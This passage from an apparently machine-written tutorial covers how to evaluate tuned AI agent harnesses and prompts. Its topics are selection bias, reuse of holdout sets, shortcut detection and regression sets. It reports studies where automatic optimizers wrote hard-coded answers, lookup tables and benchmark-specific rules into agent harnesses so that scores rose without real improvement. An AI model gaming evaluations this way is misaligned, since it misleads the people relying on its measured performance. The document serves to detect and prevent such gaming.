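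The shop can search the prompt for names, order numbers and amounts from the development items. Ding and colleagues describe a more thorough check for harnesses. A language model, supervised by a person, looks for hard-coded answers, lookup tables and rules fitted to the benchmark. It disables each one with the smallest possible edit and reruns the tuning tasks. The drop in score measures how much of the gain came from that shortcut. In one harness they found a table of where 47 kinds of household object are usually kept, along with so many fixed rules that the agent never called its language model. Across 21 cases with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain. Extra computing, such as taking a vote among several attempts, accounted for another 14%. The 54% is a minimum, because the check removes only the shortcuts it recognises.

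### The luckiest of many versions

Something other than the answer key may have inflated the validation score. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflation to choosing the winner by noisy scores on 24 tasks, which can inflate the winner's score even if every edit is sensible.

Suppose an optimizer writes 20 prompts for the refund agent, all with a true pass rate of 85%. The agent attempts 300 items once with each prompt, so each score has a standard error of 2.06 points. The optimizer keeps the prompt with the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected prompt will score about 1.87 × 2.06 = 3.9 points above its true pass rate. The team sees a score of almost 89% and believes it has made progress, but the prompt is no better than the one the team started with.

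This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt had its own 300 items. Normally all the prompts share the same items. If those items happen to be easy, all 20 scores go up together and no prompt gains an advantage. Only the noise that differs between prompts affects the choice.

Suppose that any two of the prompts give different results on 10% of the items. The variance of the item-by-item differences is then 0.10, and each prompt contributes half of it. The noise that affects which prompt wins is √(0.05/300), or 1.29 points, and the winner's score is about 2.4 points too high.

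| Equally good prompts compared | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Excess with separate items | Excess with the same items, 10% of results differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts but quickly as the set shrinks. If each of the 20 prompts were run on only 24 items, with independent results, the best one would score about 97% on average, which is 12 points too high. Ji's two tuned prompts, which tied on 24 examples, scored more than eight points apart on 120.

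Real versions do differ in quality, so it still makes sense to choose the one with the highest score, but the team should expect its lead to shrink. If the true pass rates of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 2.06 points, the highest score will be about 5.4 points above the average. Only about 2.6 points of that lead are real. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

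The same arithmetic applies to the research agent. Rewards varied across tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. GEPA compared seven versions, including the original. If all seven were equally good, the best score would be about 0.08 too high if the errors were independent, and less if they were not. The winner scored 0.09 higher on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, while the starting prompts, which had not been selected for their scores, scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks. Together these differences make up the 0.12 gap between the validation and held-out gains. Luck could therefore explain most of the gap, although the calculation doesn't prove that it did.

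Lumer and colleagues also take the gap's range over the three runs, from 0.034 to 0.160, as a sign of noise. But each run produced different prompts, so other causes could have varied too. In a separate experiment, they had the judging models score every attempt three times and used the combined result. The gap did not shrink (0.049, against 0.043 with single scoring). Each arrangement was run only twice, so this is weak evidence. Repeated judging also does not reduce the effect of chance in which 24 tasks are in the set.

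If a harness scores well on the tuning tasks by luck, an audit of its code won't reveal it. In two of the software-repair cases that Ding and colleagues examined, the tuned harnesses gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the tuning tasks, and the check found neither shortcuts nor extra computing. Both harnesses then did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Lucky selection would produce this pattern, but a shortcut that the check missed could too.

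### Searching and scoring on the same tasks

A team that tunes and reports on a single set cannot see any of this. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that several papers on harness evolution used a single set for both. It compares the two ways of testing one of the published methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal.

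In one experiment, the researchers used the method to tune the harness on all 89 tasks and scored the result on the same 89. In the other, they used it to tune on 45 tasks, chose the best harness using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The table gives success rates for a single attempt, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Same 89 tasks for tuning and scoring | 34 tasks not used in tuning |
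|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% → 73.0% (+3.1) | 63.3% → 64.5% (+1.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% → 78.6% (+2.7) | 72.1% → 72.1% (0) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% → 57.4% (+0.5) | 54.4% → 53.0% (−1.4) |

The average for the three models on the 34 new tasks was the same before and after tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, but the figures are too uncertain to support that. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 trials, so the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 points amount to about one trial each. A set of 34 tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points, by the formula in the previous section with a variance of 0.10, though averaging two runs improves this somewhat. The test could easily have missed a true gain of three points, and the single-attempt gains on the tuning tasks were not much larger than that.

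The other comparison is more damaging to the method. When a task counts as solved if any of five attempts passes, harness evolution averaged 79.0% on the 89 tasks, while the original harness averaged 82.0%. Most of harness evolution's apparent gain over the original 67.6% therefore came from trying more often, which doesn't help a customer who needs one refund.

Sometimes the purpose is to fit the agent to a particular task. Wang and colleagues also let agents rewrite their harness separately for each game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. Each harness only had to work on its own game, so it didn't need to be tested on a holdout of other games. The refund agent does need a holdout, because almost every request it gets is new.

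### When tuning carries over

Some optimizers do produce gains on new tasks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had four models rewrite the harness they were running on, starting from 49 lines of code. They tuned on 60 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which covered software, office documents, banking support and other work. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 (1.5 to 8.6). Of the two weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, with an interval that includes zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.23.

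Much of the gain came from general repairs. The original harness passed every command's full output to the model, so a single long output could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. All four models added a limit on output length in the first round. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that none of them had tuned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because of this repair. On four other unfamiliar benchmarks, where long outputs caused fewer problems, the average score rose by only 1.58 points, and the interval includes zero.

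Xu also made it harder to fit individual tasks. Each of the five rounds used new tasks, so no edit could benefit from a repeated task. A limit on added code fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the last. Earlier runs without the limit had accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks. The procedure accepted any version that ran instead of choosing among versions by score, so the winner's curse could not inflate the result.

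Accepting every working version can let through harmful changes that a regression set is meant to catch. GPT-5.6 Luna shortened the record of earlier messages so much that it deleted users' requests, then shortened it further when tasks began to run long. In a later stage, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete, and its score on the affected benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. None of the tuning tasks in that round came from that category.

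Both studies held out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Xu's 29 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7% to an average of 84.7% across three separate tuning runs, while Wang and colleagues found no gain on their 34. The studies used different models, starting harnesses and tuning tasks, so it is not clear which of these explains the difference in results.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that a prompt can generalize from little data. A generalization bound is a guarantee that the error on new cases will not exceed some figure, given the error on the tuning items. For a single prompt chosen after tuning, a common form is:

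true error ≤ tuning error + √((−ln P + ln(m/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of tuning items, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong. P is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's wording, and the team must set up that model without using the tuning items. A short, natural prompt has a fairly high probability, so −ln P is small and the guarantee is tight. Few such prompts exist, so one is unlikely to fit the items by chance, and they are too short to contain an answer key. A long, unusual prompt has a very low probability, so its guarantee is weak.

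Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Their guarantees were often within a few percentage points of the measured error, but they had thousands of examples, in tasks such as image classification. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried it with 150 to 300 examples on prompts that ask a model whether an online comment is hate speech. They made suitable prompts more probable by first showing the language model a sentence about the task. Their best guarantee, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", was an error of at most 46.8%, while the measured error was 11.2%. They acknowledge that the guarantee is too loose to be useful, though many bounds for neural networks exceed 100% and so give no information.

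They also tuned a prompt for accuracy alone. The resulting prompt was much longer and included a list of protected characteristics and a clause about intent. It had the lowest error on the tuning examples (8.7%) but an error of 14.1% on the test. The short prompt had an error of 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on the test. The theory predicts this pattern, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

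The formula is of little use to a team with a long agent prompt. With 300 items and a 10% risk, it would add 21 points to the tuning error of the short hate-speech prompt (ln P = −17.4) and 39 points to that of the long one (ln P = −83.3). A system prompt of a thousand words might have an ln P of around −2,000, which would add more than 180 points. Such a prompt may still generalize well, but the bound can't show it. The refund shop's 600 holdout items measure the pass rate to within about 3 points, whatever the prompt's length.

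### When a gap is a warning

Suppose the tuned refund agent passes 89% of the development items and 85% of the holdout items. With random samples of 300 and 600 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so gaps of up to 5 points are common even without tuning. If the version is the best of 20, luck in the selection adds another 2 to 4 points on average. The 4-point gap is therefore not a concern, but a 12-point gap would be too large for sampling error and selection to explain, and the shop should look for copied answers, narrow rules or a difference in how the two sets were drawn.

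The gap between two scores also depends on whether one set is harder, as it did for the research agent. It is better to run the old version on both sets and compare the gains. The holdout gains below have a margin of about 2.5 points, assuming the two versions give different results on 10% of the items.

| Gain on development set | Gain on holdout | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 5 points | The improvement carries over almost completely |
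| 6 | 3 | Part of the development gain was luck or fitting; the version is still better |
| 6 | 0 | A warning: there is no evidence of improvement on new requests |
| 6 | −4 | The edits probably harm requests outside the development set |

In the second case, the shop can release the new version as long as it reports the holdout result. Lumer and colleagues were in this position. Their development gain was far too high, but a smaller gain was real. If the holdout gain is zero or negative, the engineers should look for the cause in the prompt and the development records, without reading the failed holdout items.

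A gap that widens during tuning is a stronger warning than a single large gap. Luck explains less and less of it, because trying 100 prompts instead of 20 adds only about a point by chance, while rules and copied answers can keep accumulating. The shop can watch for this without using the holdout by setting aside 100 of the 300 development items as a validation set. The optimizer may use these items to compare versions but not to write them.

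To test how much such a set helps, Ding and colleagues compared the harness that scored best on the tuning tasks with the one that scored best on separate validation tasks. On held-out tasks, the harness chosen on validation tasks did better in 10 of 16 cases and worse in 6. It gained an average of 8.5 points in software repair but only 0.8 on a set of mathematics questions, where the validation set had 18 items. In 14 of the 16 cases, the held-out gain was still smaller than the gain on the tuning tasks. Choosing the harness with the best validation score inflates that score too, so the shop still needs the holdout for its estimate.

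Similar scores on the development set and the holdout do not prove that the tuning was sound. A shortcut that works throughout a benchmark raises both scores, and so do near copies of the same request in both sets. If every damaged item in the shop's log were a kettle, a rule that approved all kettle refunds would do as well on the holdout as on the development set, but it would wrongly approve a refund for a kettle that worked.

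## Keeping a holdout valid when it is used again and again

The refund shop's 600 holdout items measure a pass rate to within about 3 points, as long as the items did not influence the version being tested. The first version tested meets this condition, but later ones may not. If the first scores 82% and the engineers respond by undoing a prompt edit, the next version depends partly on which 600 requests the shop happened to draw. Although nobody has read an item, the engineers have learned something about the items from the score.

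### How scores wear out a holdout

Suppose an engineer writes 20 extra sentences for the prompt, none of which really helps or harms. Each changes the result on 12 of the 600 items, and each change is equally likely to be from fail to pass or from pass to fail. She tries the sentences on the holdout one at a time and keeps those that raise the score. About eight will raise it by chance, by three or four items each. If she adds all eight to the prompt and their effects add up, the score rises by about 4.5 points although the agent is no better. If their effects overlap, the rise will be smaller but still due to chance. If she had kept only the best sentence, chance would have added about one point.

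Contest leaderboards have the same problem, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the easy case, in which a team fixes k versions before it sees any holdout score. The chance that any of the k measured pass rates is wrong by more than ε is then at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of items. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 600 items, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points for one version, 7.1 for ten and 9.4 for a thousand. The margin for one version is larger than the usual 3 points because the formula has to hold for every pass rate. The margin grows with √(log(k)/n), where k is the number of versions and n is the number of items, so each extra version adds little to it.

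If each version depends on earlier scores, k has to count every version the team could have ended up testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) derives one of its guarantees by counting the possible replies. Ten pass-or-fail answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each could lead the team to a different next version. An exact score on 600 items has 601 possible values, so ten exact scores can come out in about 6 × 10²⁷ ways. The table uses these counts as k in the formula.

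| What the team learns from each of ten looks | Possible outcomes | Guaranteed margin for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | ±5.5 points |
| Pass or fail, with no more answers after the second fail | 56 | ±8.0 |
| Pass or fail | 1,024 | ±9.4 |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 1.7 × 10¹³ | ±16.9 |
| Exact score | 6 × 10²⁷ | ±23.7 |

Each look at the holdout multiplies the number of possible outcomes, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of looks, k. For a holdout of n examples, the bound on the error therefore grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

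These are worst cases, and an ordinary team would do much better. But Blum and Hardt describe an attack that makes the error grow at this rate. In a contest with yes-or-no questions, a participant submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On 600 questions, the final list would score about 59% with 100 random lists and about 77% with 1,000, but in both cases it would score 50% on new questions.

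The attack requires control over the answer to each question. An optimizer that cannot see the holdout requests lacks that control, but it can still accumulate edits that score well by chance, as the engineer did with her sentences.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient scoring program can keep its estimates even roughly valid for more than about n² versions chosen in this way. The two best-known remedies avoid this limit by answering fewer questions.

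### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues put a program, Thresholdout, between the team and the holdout. It works as follows:

1. The team sets a threshold, such as 4 points, a level of random noise, and a budget for the number of holdout results that the program may reveal.
2. For each version, the program calculates the pass rates on the development and holdout sets. It adds noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two rates exceeds it.
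3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the development pass rate. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout pass rate with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise limits each item's influence on a reply, a property known as differential privacy. The replies therefore reveal little about particular items, however the team chooses its next version. The number of versions the team can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit.

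To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples equally into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%. When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, the accuracy estimate was valid to within the 4-point threshold. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

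The proof behind this method requires far more holdout items than the shop has. Under the proof's constants, the shop would need about 4.5 million items to guarantee an error of at most 5 points for 20 versions with 95% confidence, even with a budget of only one revealed result. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

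The shop could still use the procedure as a rule of thumb, but the replies would be coarse. Random sets of 300 and 600 items often differ by up to 5 points by chance, without any tuning, so a lower threshold would waste the budget on these differences. With a threshold of 5 points, a version that passes 89% of the development items and 85% of the holdout would usually get the reply "89%". The shop could conclude from this that nothing has gone badly wrong, but 89% is not a pass rate to publish. A one-sided variant, which reacts only when the development score is higher, saves some of the budget but has the same flaw.

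The second row of the table above comes from SparseValidate, a simpler program in the same paper. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a version passes at least 80% of the items, and stops once it has given one of the two answers a set number of times. This suits the shop better, because a release decision usually needs only a yes or no.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method publishes only the best score so far. The team chooses a margin in advance. If a new version beats the published best by more than the margin, the method publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, and the team learns only that the new version did not beat it by enough. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, so even thousands of attempts reveal little about the holdout.

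In a simulated contest with 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack greatly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the best of the random lists submitted. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest with the Ladder. The rankings barely changed, and only a few neighbouring places in the top ten moved.

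For the shop's 600 items and 20 versions, the formal guarantee is an error of no more than 36 points, even with the best choice of margin. This bound shrinks with the cube root of n, the number of items, so halving it takes about eight times as many items. Hardt later improved the rate to n^0.4 by adding randomness. If several people each have their own Ladder on the same holdout, the number of items needed rises in proportion to the number of people, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A shop's four engineers should therefore share one Ladder.

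A practical form of the Ladder sets its own margin, at one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new version and the best one so far. If the two give different results on 10% of the shop's items, the margin is 1.3 points. A version that is no better than the best will exceed it about one time in six, so a stricter margin of 2.5 points is safer. But a version that is really two points better would exceed the stricter margin only about a third of the time.

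The Ladder also cannot report a decline. If an edit cuts the agent's pass rate from 85% to 79%, the published figure stays at 85%. This is harmless on a leaderboard, which only has to rank the best entries, but the shop needs to know about such a drop before a release. The shop would need a separate yes-or-no answer on whether the new version is clearly worse than the current one.

### Why reuse has done less harm than feared

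Reuse has done much less damage in practice than the worst cases suggest. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, and found that progress on the old images carried over to the new ones. But they could not easily separate the effects of reuse from differences between the old and new images.

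*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided that difficulty by using 120 machine learning competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle divides each hidden test set into two parts, usually at random. Participants see their score on the public part after each submission, while the private part decides the final ranking. If participants had overfitted the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

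Repeated use of the public test data mostly did not inflate scores in the contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied. The largest contest scored by accuracy had more than 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores were nearly identical. In another of the four largest, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public data than on the private data. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had clearly larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues did not attribute these to overfitting through reuse. In one, the public and private data were not comparable samples. In three others, the public or private set had between 90 and 209 examples, and the fifth contest had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

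Blum and Hardt explain this by noting that an analyst who uses the holdout only to check whether the latest version is well above the previous best is, in effect, following the Ladder by hand. The engineer with her 20 sentences went wrong because she combined many differences that were each too small to mean anything.

The Kaggle results are weak evidence for a set as small as the shop's. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting through reuse, though they call for more research before treating this as a firm rule. Random error is about four times as large with 600 items as with 10,000, and so are the gains a team can accumulate by luck. The contests with very small sets are also inconclusive, because noise alone could explain their gaps, and the contest with seven people has the added problem of grouped items.

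Automatic optimizers can also test far more versions than a team of people and can respond to every score. The best evidence that this need not spoil the result comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Over eight days, its system proposed 99 rewrites of an agent that improves code. The system ran each rewrite on a fixed set of tasks and kept only those that beat the best score so far on hidden data. The agent that did the rewriting saw all the earlier scores. The system kept seven rewrites, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778.

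Srikanth and colleagues say that these scores alone cannot show that the agent improved on other work, so they tested it on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent did better than the original on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. The rule for keeping rewrites resembles a Ladder with no margin, which may have helped. One slight sign of wear is that an agent from about halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the selection tasks, which is also plausible.

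*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result with a much smaller set. It used an optimizer called Meta-Harness on an agent that answers questions about company filings. The optimizer chose the best of nine candidates by their scores on 30 questions, where the winner scored 84.4% and the untuned harness 81.1%. On 45 sealed questions, the winner scored 9.8 points below the untuned harness (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 16.9). The optimizer had also used the 30 selection questions for tuning, so the loss reflects tuning as well as repeated scoring.

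The refund shop should therefore keep its optimizer on the 100 validation items and away from the 600.

### Shortcuts that every item shares

As the kettle rule showed, even a fresh holdout cannot reveal a shortcut that works on all its items. The program that turns logged requests into test items could create another such shortcut if it always put the disputed order first in the customer's list. An agent that always refunds the first order would pass these items, but it would refund the wrong order in the live system, where the list is sorted by date.

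Zhu and colleagues found a similar regularity in OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as millions of dollars, are followed by a table on the next line of text. An optimizer could write a rule to look for units just above the table. The rule would pass a test on held-out questions about the same documents but fail on documents that put the units elsewhere.

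Their method for finding such rules, CHASE, uses two coding agents. One edits the harness, and the other looks for a way to present the benchmark's tasks differently that removes the harness's gain without changing the tasks, answers or scoring. If the loss also appears on separate tasks, later versions of the harness must keep nearly all their gain under the changed presentation too.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 51 hard software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, using 30 for development and sealing the other 21. The change they confirmed put tags around the bug description and reversed the order of fields in each tool's output. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, an optimizer that checks its edits on held-out tasks but does not vary the presentation. Each harness attempted each sealed task five times under each presentation.

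| Harness | Original presentation | Changed presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 56.19% | 57.14% |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76% (+8.57) | 60.95% (+3.81) |
| CHASE | 67.62% (+11.43) | 67.62% (+10.48) |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half its gain, while CHASE kept nearly all of its own. But with 21 tasks and 105 trials in each cell, HarnessEvolve's lost gain comes from four fewer passes for HarnessEvolve and one more for the untuned harness. The confidence intervals for the score differences between the two methods include zero. CHASE also had an advantage because it had selected its final harness under this same change, which was new to HarnessEvolve.

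A test with planted shortcuts gives stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues wrote 320 artificial accounting tasks, sealed 208 of them, and then removed the shortcuts from copies of the sealed tasks. On the copies, HarnessEvolve's gain over the untuned harness fell from 11.7 points to 3.0 (95% confidence interval for the drop: 2.4 to 14.9 points), while CHASE's gain rose from 5.3 points to 23.1. All the harnesses scored far lower on the copies, where even CHASE reached only 38.3%. A gain on sealed tasks can therefore come largely from shortcuts, but the test doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in real benchmarks.

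The shop can borrow the idea without a second agent. It copies its 300 development items with the customer's orders shuffled, then runs the old and new versions on both the originals and the copies. If the new version's gain shrinks on the copies, the new version relies on the order of the list. This takes more trials but doesn't use up any of the holdout. It finds only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to test for, so the shop should start with whatever its export program adds or rearranges.

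### Public and private benchmark parts

Benchmark maintainers face the problem of reuse on a larger scale, because thousands of outsiders may tune against the same items. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, participants had all 12,000 test inputs but none of the labels. The public score used 3,600 of the inputs, and the final ranking used the other 8,400. Participants could overfit the 3,600 through repeated submissions but got no feedback on the rest until the contest ended.

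The public part of SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks from 11 software repositories. The agent cannot see the tests that decide whether its repair works, but developers can get both the tests and the reference solutions. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran the reference solutions to check that their changes in presentation had broken nothing. They sealed 21 of the tasks only by not using them until the end, so the makers of the underlying model could still have trained on those tasks, deliberately or not.

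Such contamination does the most harm to claims about an agent's absolute ability. It affects comparisons between two harnesses around the same model less, because both start with the same knowledge, although a harness could still help the model recall an answer. Keeping items unpublished, as *DoGBench* and *AgentFairBench* do with part of their material, guards against training on them. But a private set still becomes less valid with repeated use if every submission gets an exact score, because each score reveals some information about the set. A team reading a benchmark's leaderboard therefore needs to know how often entrants could submit and what they learned each time, as well as whether the items were secret.

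The shop's log is private, so no model has been trained on it. But each holdout run sends 600 requests to the company that hosts the model, so the shop needs a contract that forbids training on them.

### Rules for the shop's holdout

With 600 items, the shop cannot rely on either remedy's formal guarantee, so it has to limit how many times it looks at the holdout. Ten looks is reasonable for one set of items. No experiment has established the right number, but the shop can use the table of margins above to check what its choice implies. A look is any run whose result could influence a later version, including a run someone stopped halfway after seeing the score and every query from an optimizer. A run that crashed before anyone saw a result does not count.

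Most versions should never reach the holdout. In *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a related proposal for scientific data, researchers would form hypotheses on one set and use the holdout only to confirm them before publication. For the shop, this means testing on the holdout only versions that it would release if they did well.

One person who does not work on the agent should keep the holdout, ideally whoever wrote its success criteria. That person should store the items, criteria and trial records where the engineers, the optimizer and the agent cannot open them. The records need as much protection as the items, because a record of a failed trial contains the customer's request and shows what went wrong.

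The keeper runs the version and reports only what the decision requires. If the team has agreed beforehand that a new version must score no more than 2 points below the current one, a pass or a fail is enough. The keeper can share the exact pass rate once the team has committed to releasing that version. While tuning continues, the keeper should not break the result down by type of request, since separate scores for ten types reveal far more than one total.

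The shop logs every look at the holdout, recording the date, the version, who asked, the reply, and what the team did next. The last entry matters most because ten looks that each led to a release without further changes do little harm, while three that each led the engineers to revise the prompt may do more. When the shop publishes a pass rate, it should say which look produced it, as in "85% on 600 holdout items, fourth look".

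After the tenth look, or sooner if the shop's products or policies have changed, the keeper draws 600 fresh requests from recent traffic and cleans and groups them as before. If writing 600 sets of criteria at once is too much work, the keeper can replace 200 items each quarter. At first, the keeper should also report the pass rate on the 200 new items separately, though its margin of error is about 5 points when the pass rate is 85%.

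Replacing the whole holdout also lets the shop measure how much reuse inflated scores on the old one. The keeper runs the current version and one that the engineers finished before anyone looked at the old holdout on both sets. If both versions score lower on the new items, the requests have probably become harder. If the current version's lead over the older one shrinks from 6 points to 1, much of that lead probably came from reuse. If the two versions give different results on 10% of the items, chance alone can shift the lead by about 3.6 points either way, so the comparison will reveal only a large effect of reuse.

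The 600 old items then move permanently to the development set, where the engineers can now read the failures. Later requests from the same customers also go into the development set.

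## Building and reading the regression set

When the agent reliably passes a development item, including one retired from the holdout, the shop can move it to the regression set. The engineers rerun this set after every change to see whether they have broken anything.

### Where the items come from

The shop's 200 regression items come from fixed bugs, production incidents, and development items that the agent now handles. Anthropic recommends searching the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that affect users most. It also suggests turning the checks that staff make by hand before each release into items.

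Suppose an engineer has fixed an agent that wrongly counted the return period from the order date. She writes an item that would expose the mistake and runs it on both the faulty and the repaired versions. If the faulty version passes, the item does not test the repair. She then writes a second item about a customer who really is too late, because an agent that approved every late return would pass the first. Anthropic more generally recommends testing both the cases where the agent should do something and the cases where it shouldn't.

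Incidents are harder to turn into items, because a rerun seldom follows the same steps. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) address this by recording every point where a run depends on something unpredictable, such as a reply from the model. To test new code, an engineer replays some of these records and runs the rest live. If the refund agent once paid an account named in a forged receipt, the shop could replay the model's decision to pay and check whether a new payment guard blocks the payment.

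Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures. In all six cases, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code and on harmless changes. The researchers also deliberately weakened the guards, and the tests caught every change that let the unsafe action through. Tests that replayed everything caught none, presumably because the guard never ran. The trial was small, with only six incidents and simulated model replies. Replaying a recorded decision also can't show whether a new prompt would make the model decide differently, so the shop still needs live trials.

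The shop needs a rule for when a development item counts as reliable. If the agent passes an item 70% of the time, it has a 34% chance of passing three trials in a row, so three passes are too few. It has only a 3% chance of passing ten in a row, but for an item with a 90% pass rate that chance is still 35%. The shop therefore requires ten passes out of ten on two successive versions, which would happen about 12% of the time for an item with a 90% pass rate.

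Moving these items out makes the development set harder, so its pass rate falls even though the agent has not changed. The engineers record each move in the versioned list and compare development scores only on items that appear in both versions. An item leaves the regression set when a change in the shop's policy makes its old answer wrong. Somebody other than the engineer whose change made the agent fail the item should approve its removal.

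### Why a high score is not a sign of quality

Every item is in the regression set because the agent passed it, so an agent that mishandles 40% of requests could still score 100% on the set. Old bugs also make up a far larger share of the set than of ordinary traffic. The pass rate therefore doesn't estimate how well the agent handles customers' requests, and because it starts near 100%, it can fall much further than it can rise.

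In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured this lopsidedness by having two versions of the Llama model each answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Of the questions the older version got right at least eight times, the newer version did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Of those the older version got right at most twice, the newer version did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. These counts exclude questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall, but a team that tested it only on the older version's successes would have seen nothing but declines.

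### What a net score hides

The current version of the refund agent passes 198 of the 200 regression items, and a new version passes 195. The new version fails four items that the current one passes, and passes one that the current one fails. If it had fixed both old failures and broken only two items, the score would have stayed at 198. The engineers therefore need a list of the items that changed as well as the total.

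A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied negative flips in image classifiers by training the same network twice from different random starting points. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images, one copy was right and the other wrong. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many, leaving accuracy unchanged.

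Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide flips by all items, which gives 5.2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items the old model got right, which would give 6.6% for the same two networks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the new model's errors, and by that measure 24% of the second network's errors are new. For the refund agent, four of the new version's five failures are new.

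Updating a language model can also make it fail tasks that the earlier version solved. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On a set of short programming problems, the older models had solved 121 to 296 problems, and each update led to failures on 17 to 40 of those. Each model attempted each problem only once, so some of these failures may reflect small differences in reliability.

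Rerunning only the items most likely to break would save trials. Sheng and Lu tested whether these are the items on which the old model was least confident. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence predicted flips fairly well, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On one of the two programming sets, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. An agent's work is closer to programming than to multiple choice, so the refund shop should rerun the whole regression set.

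Prompt changes have similar effects. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used an optimizer to rewrite prompts for two models and recorded which test items changed. The table shows five of their nine comparisons.

| Task | Model | Test items | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details from requests | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
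| Following exact instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
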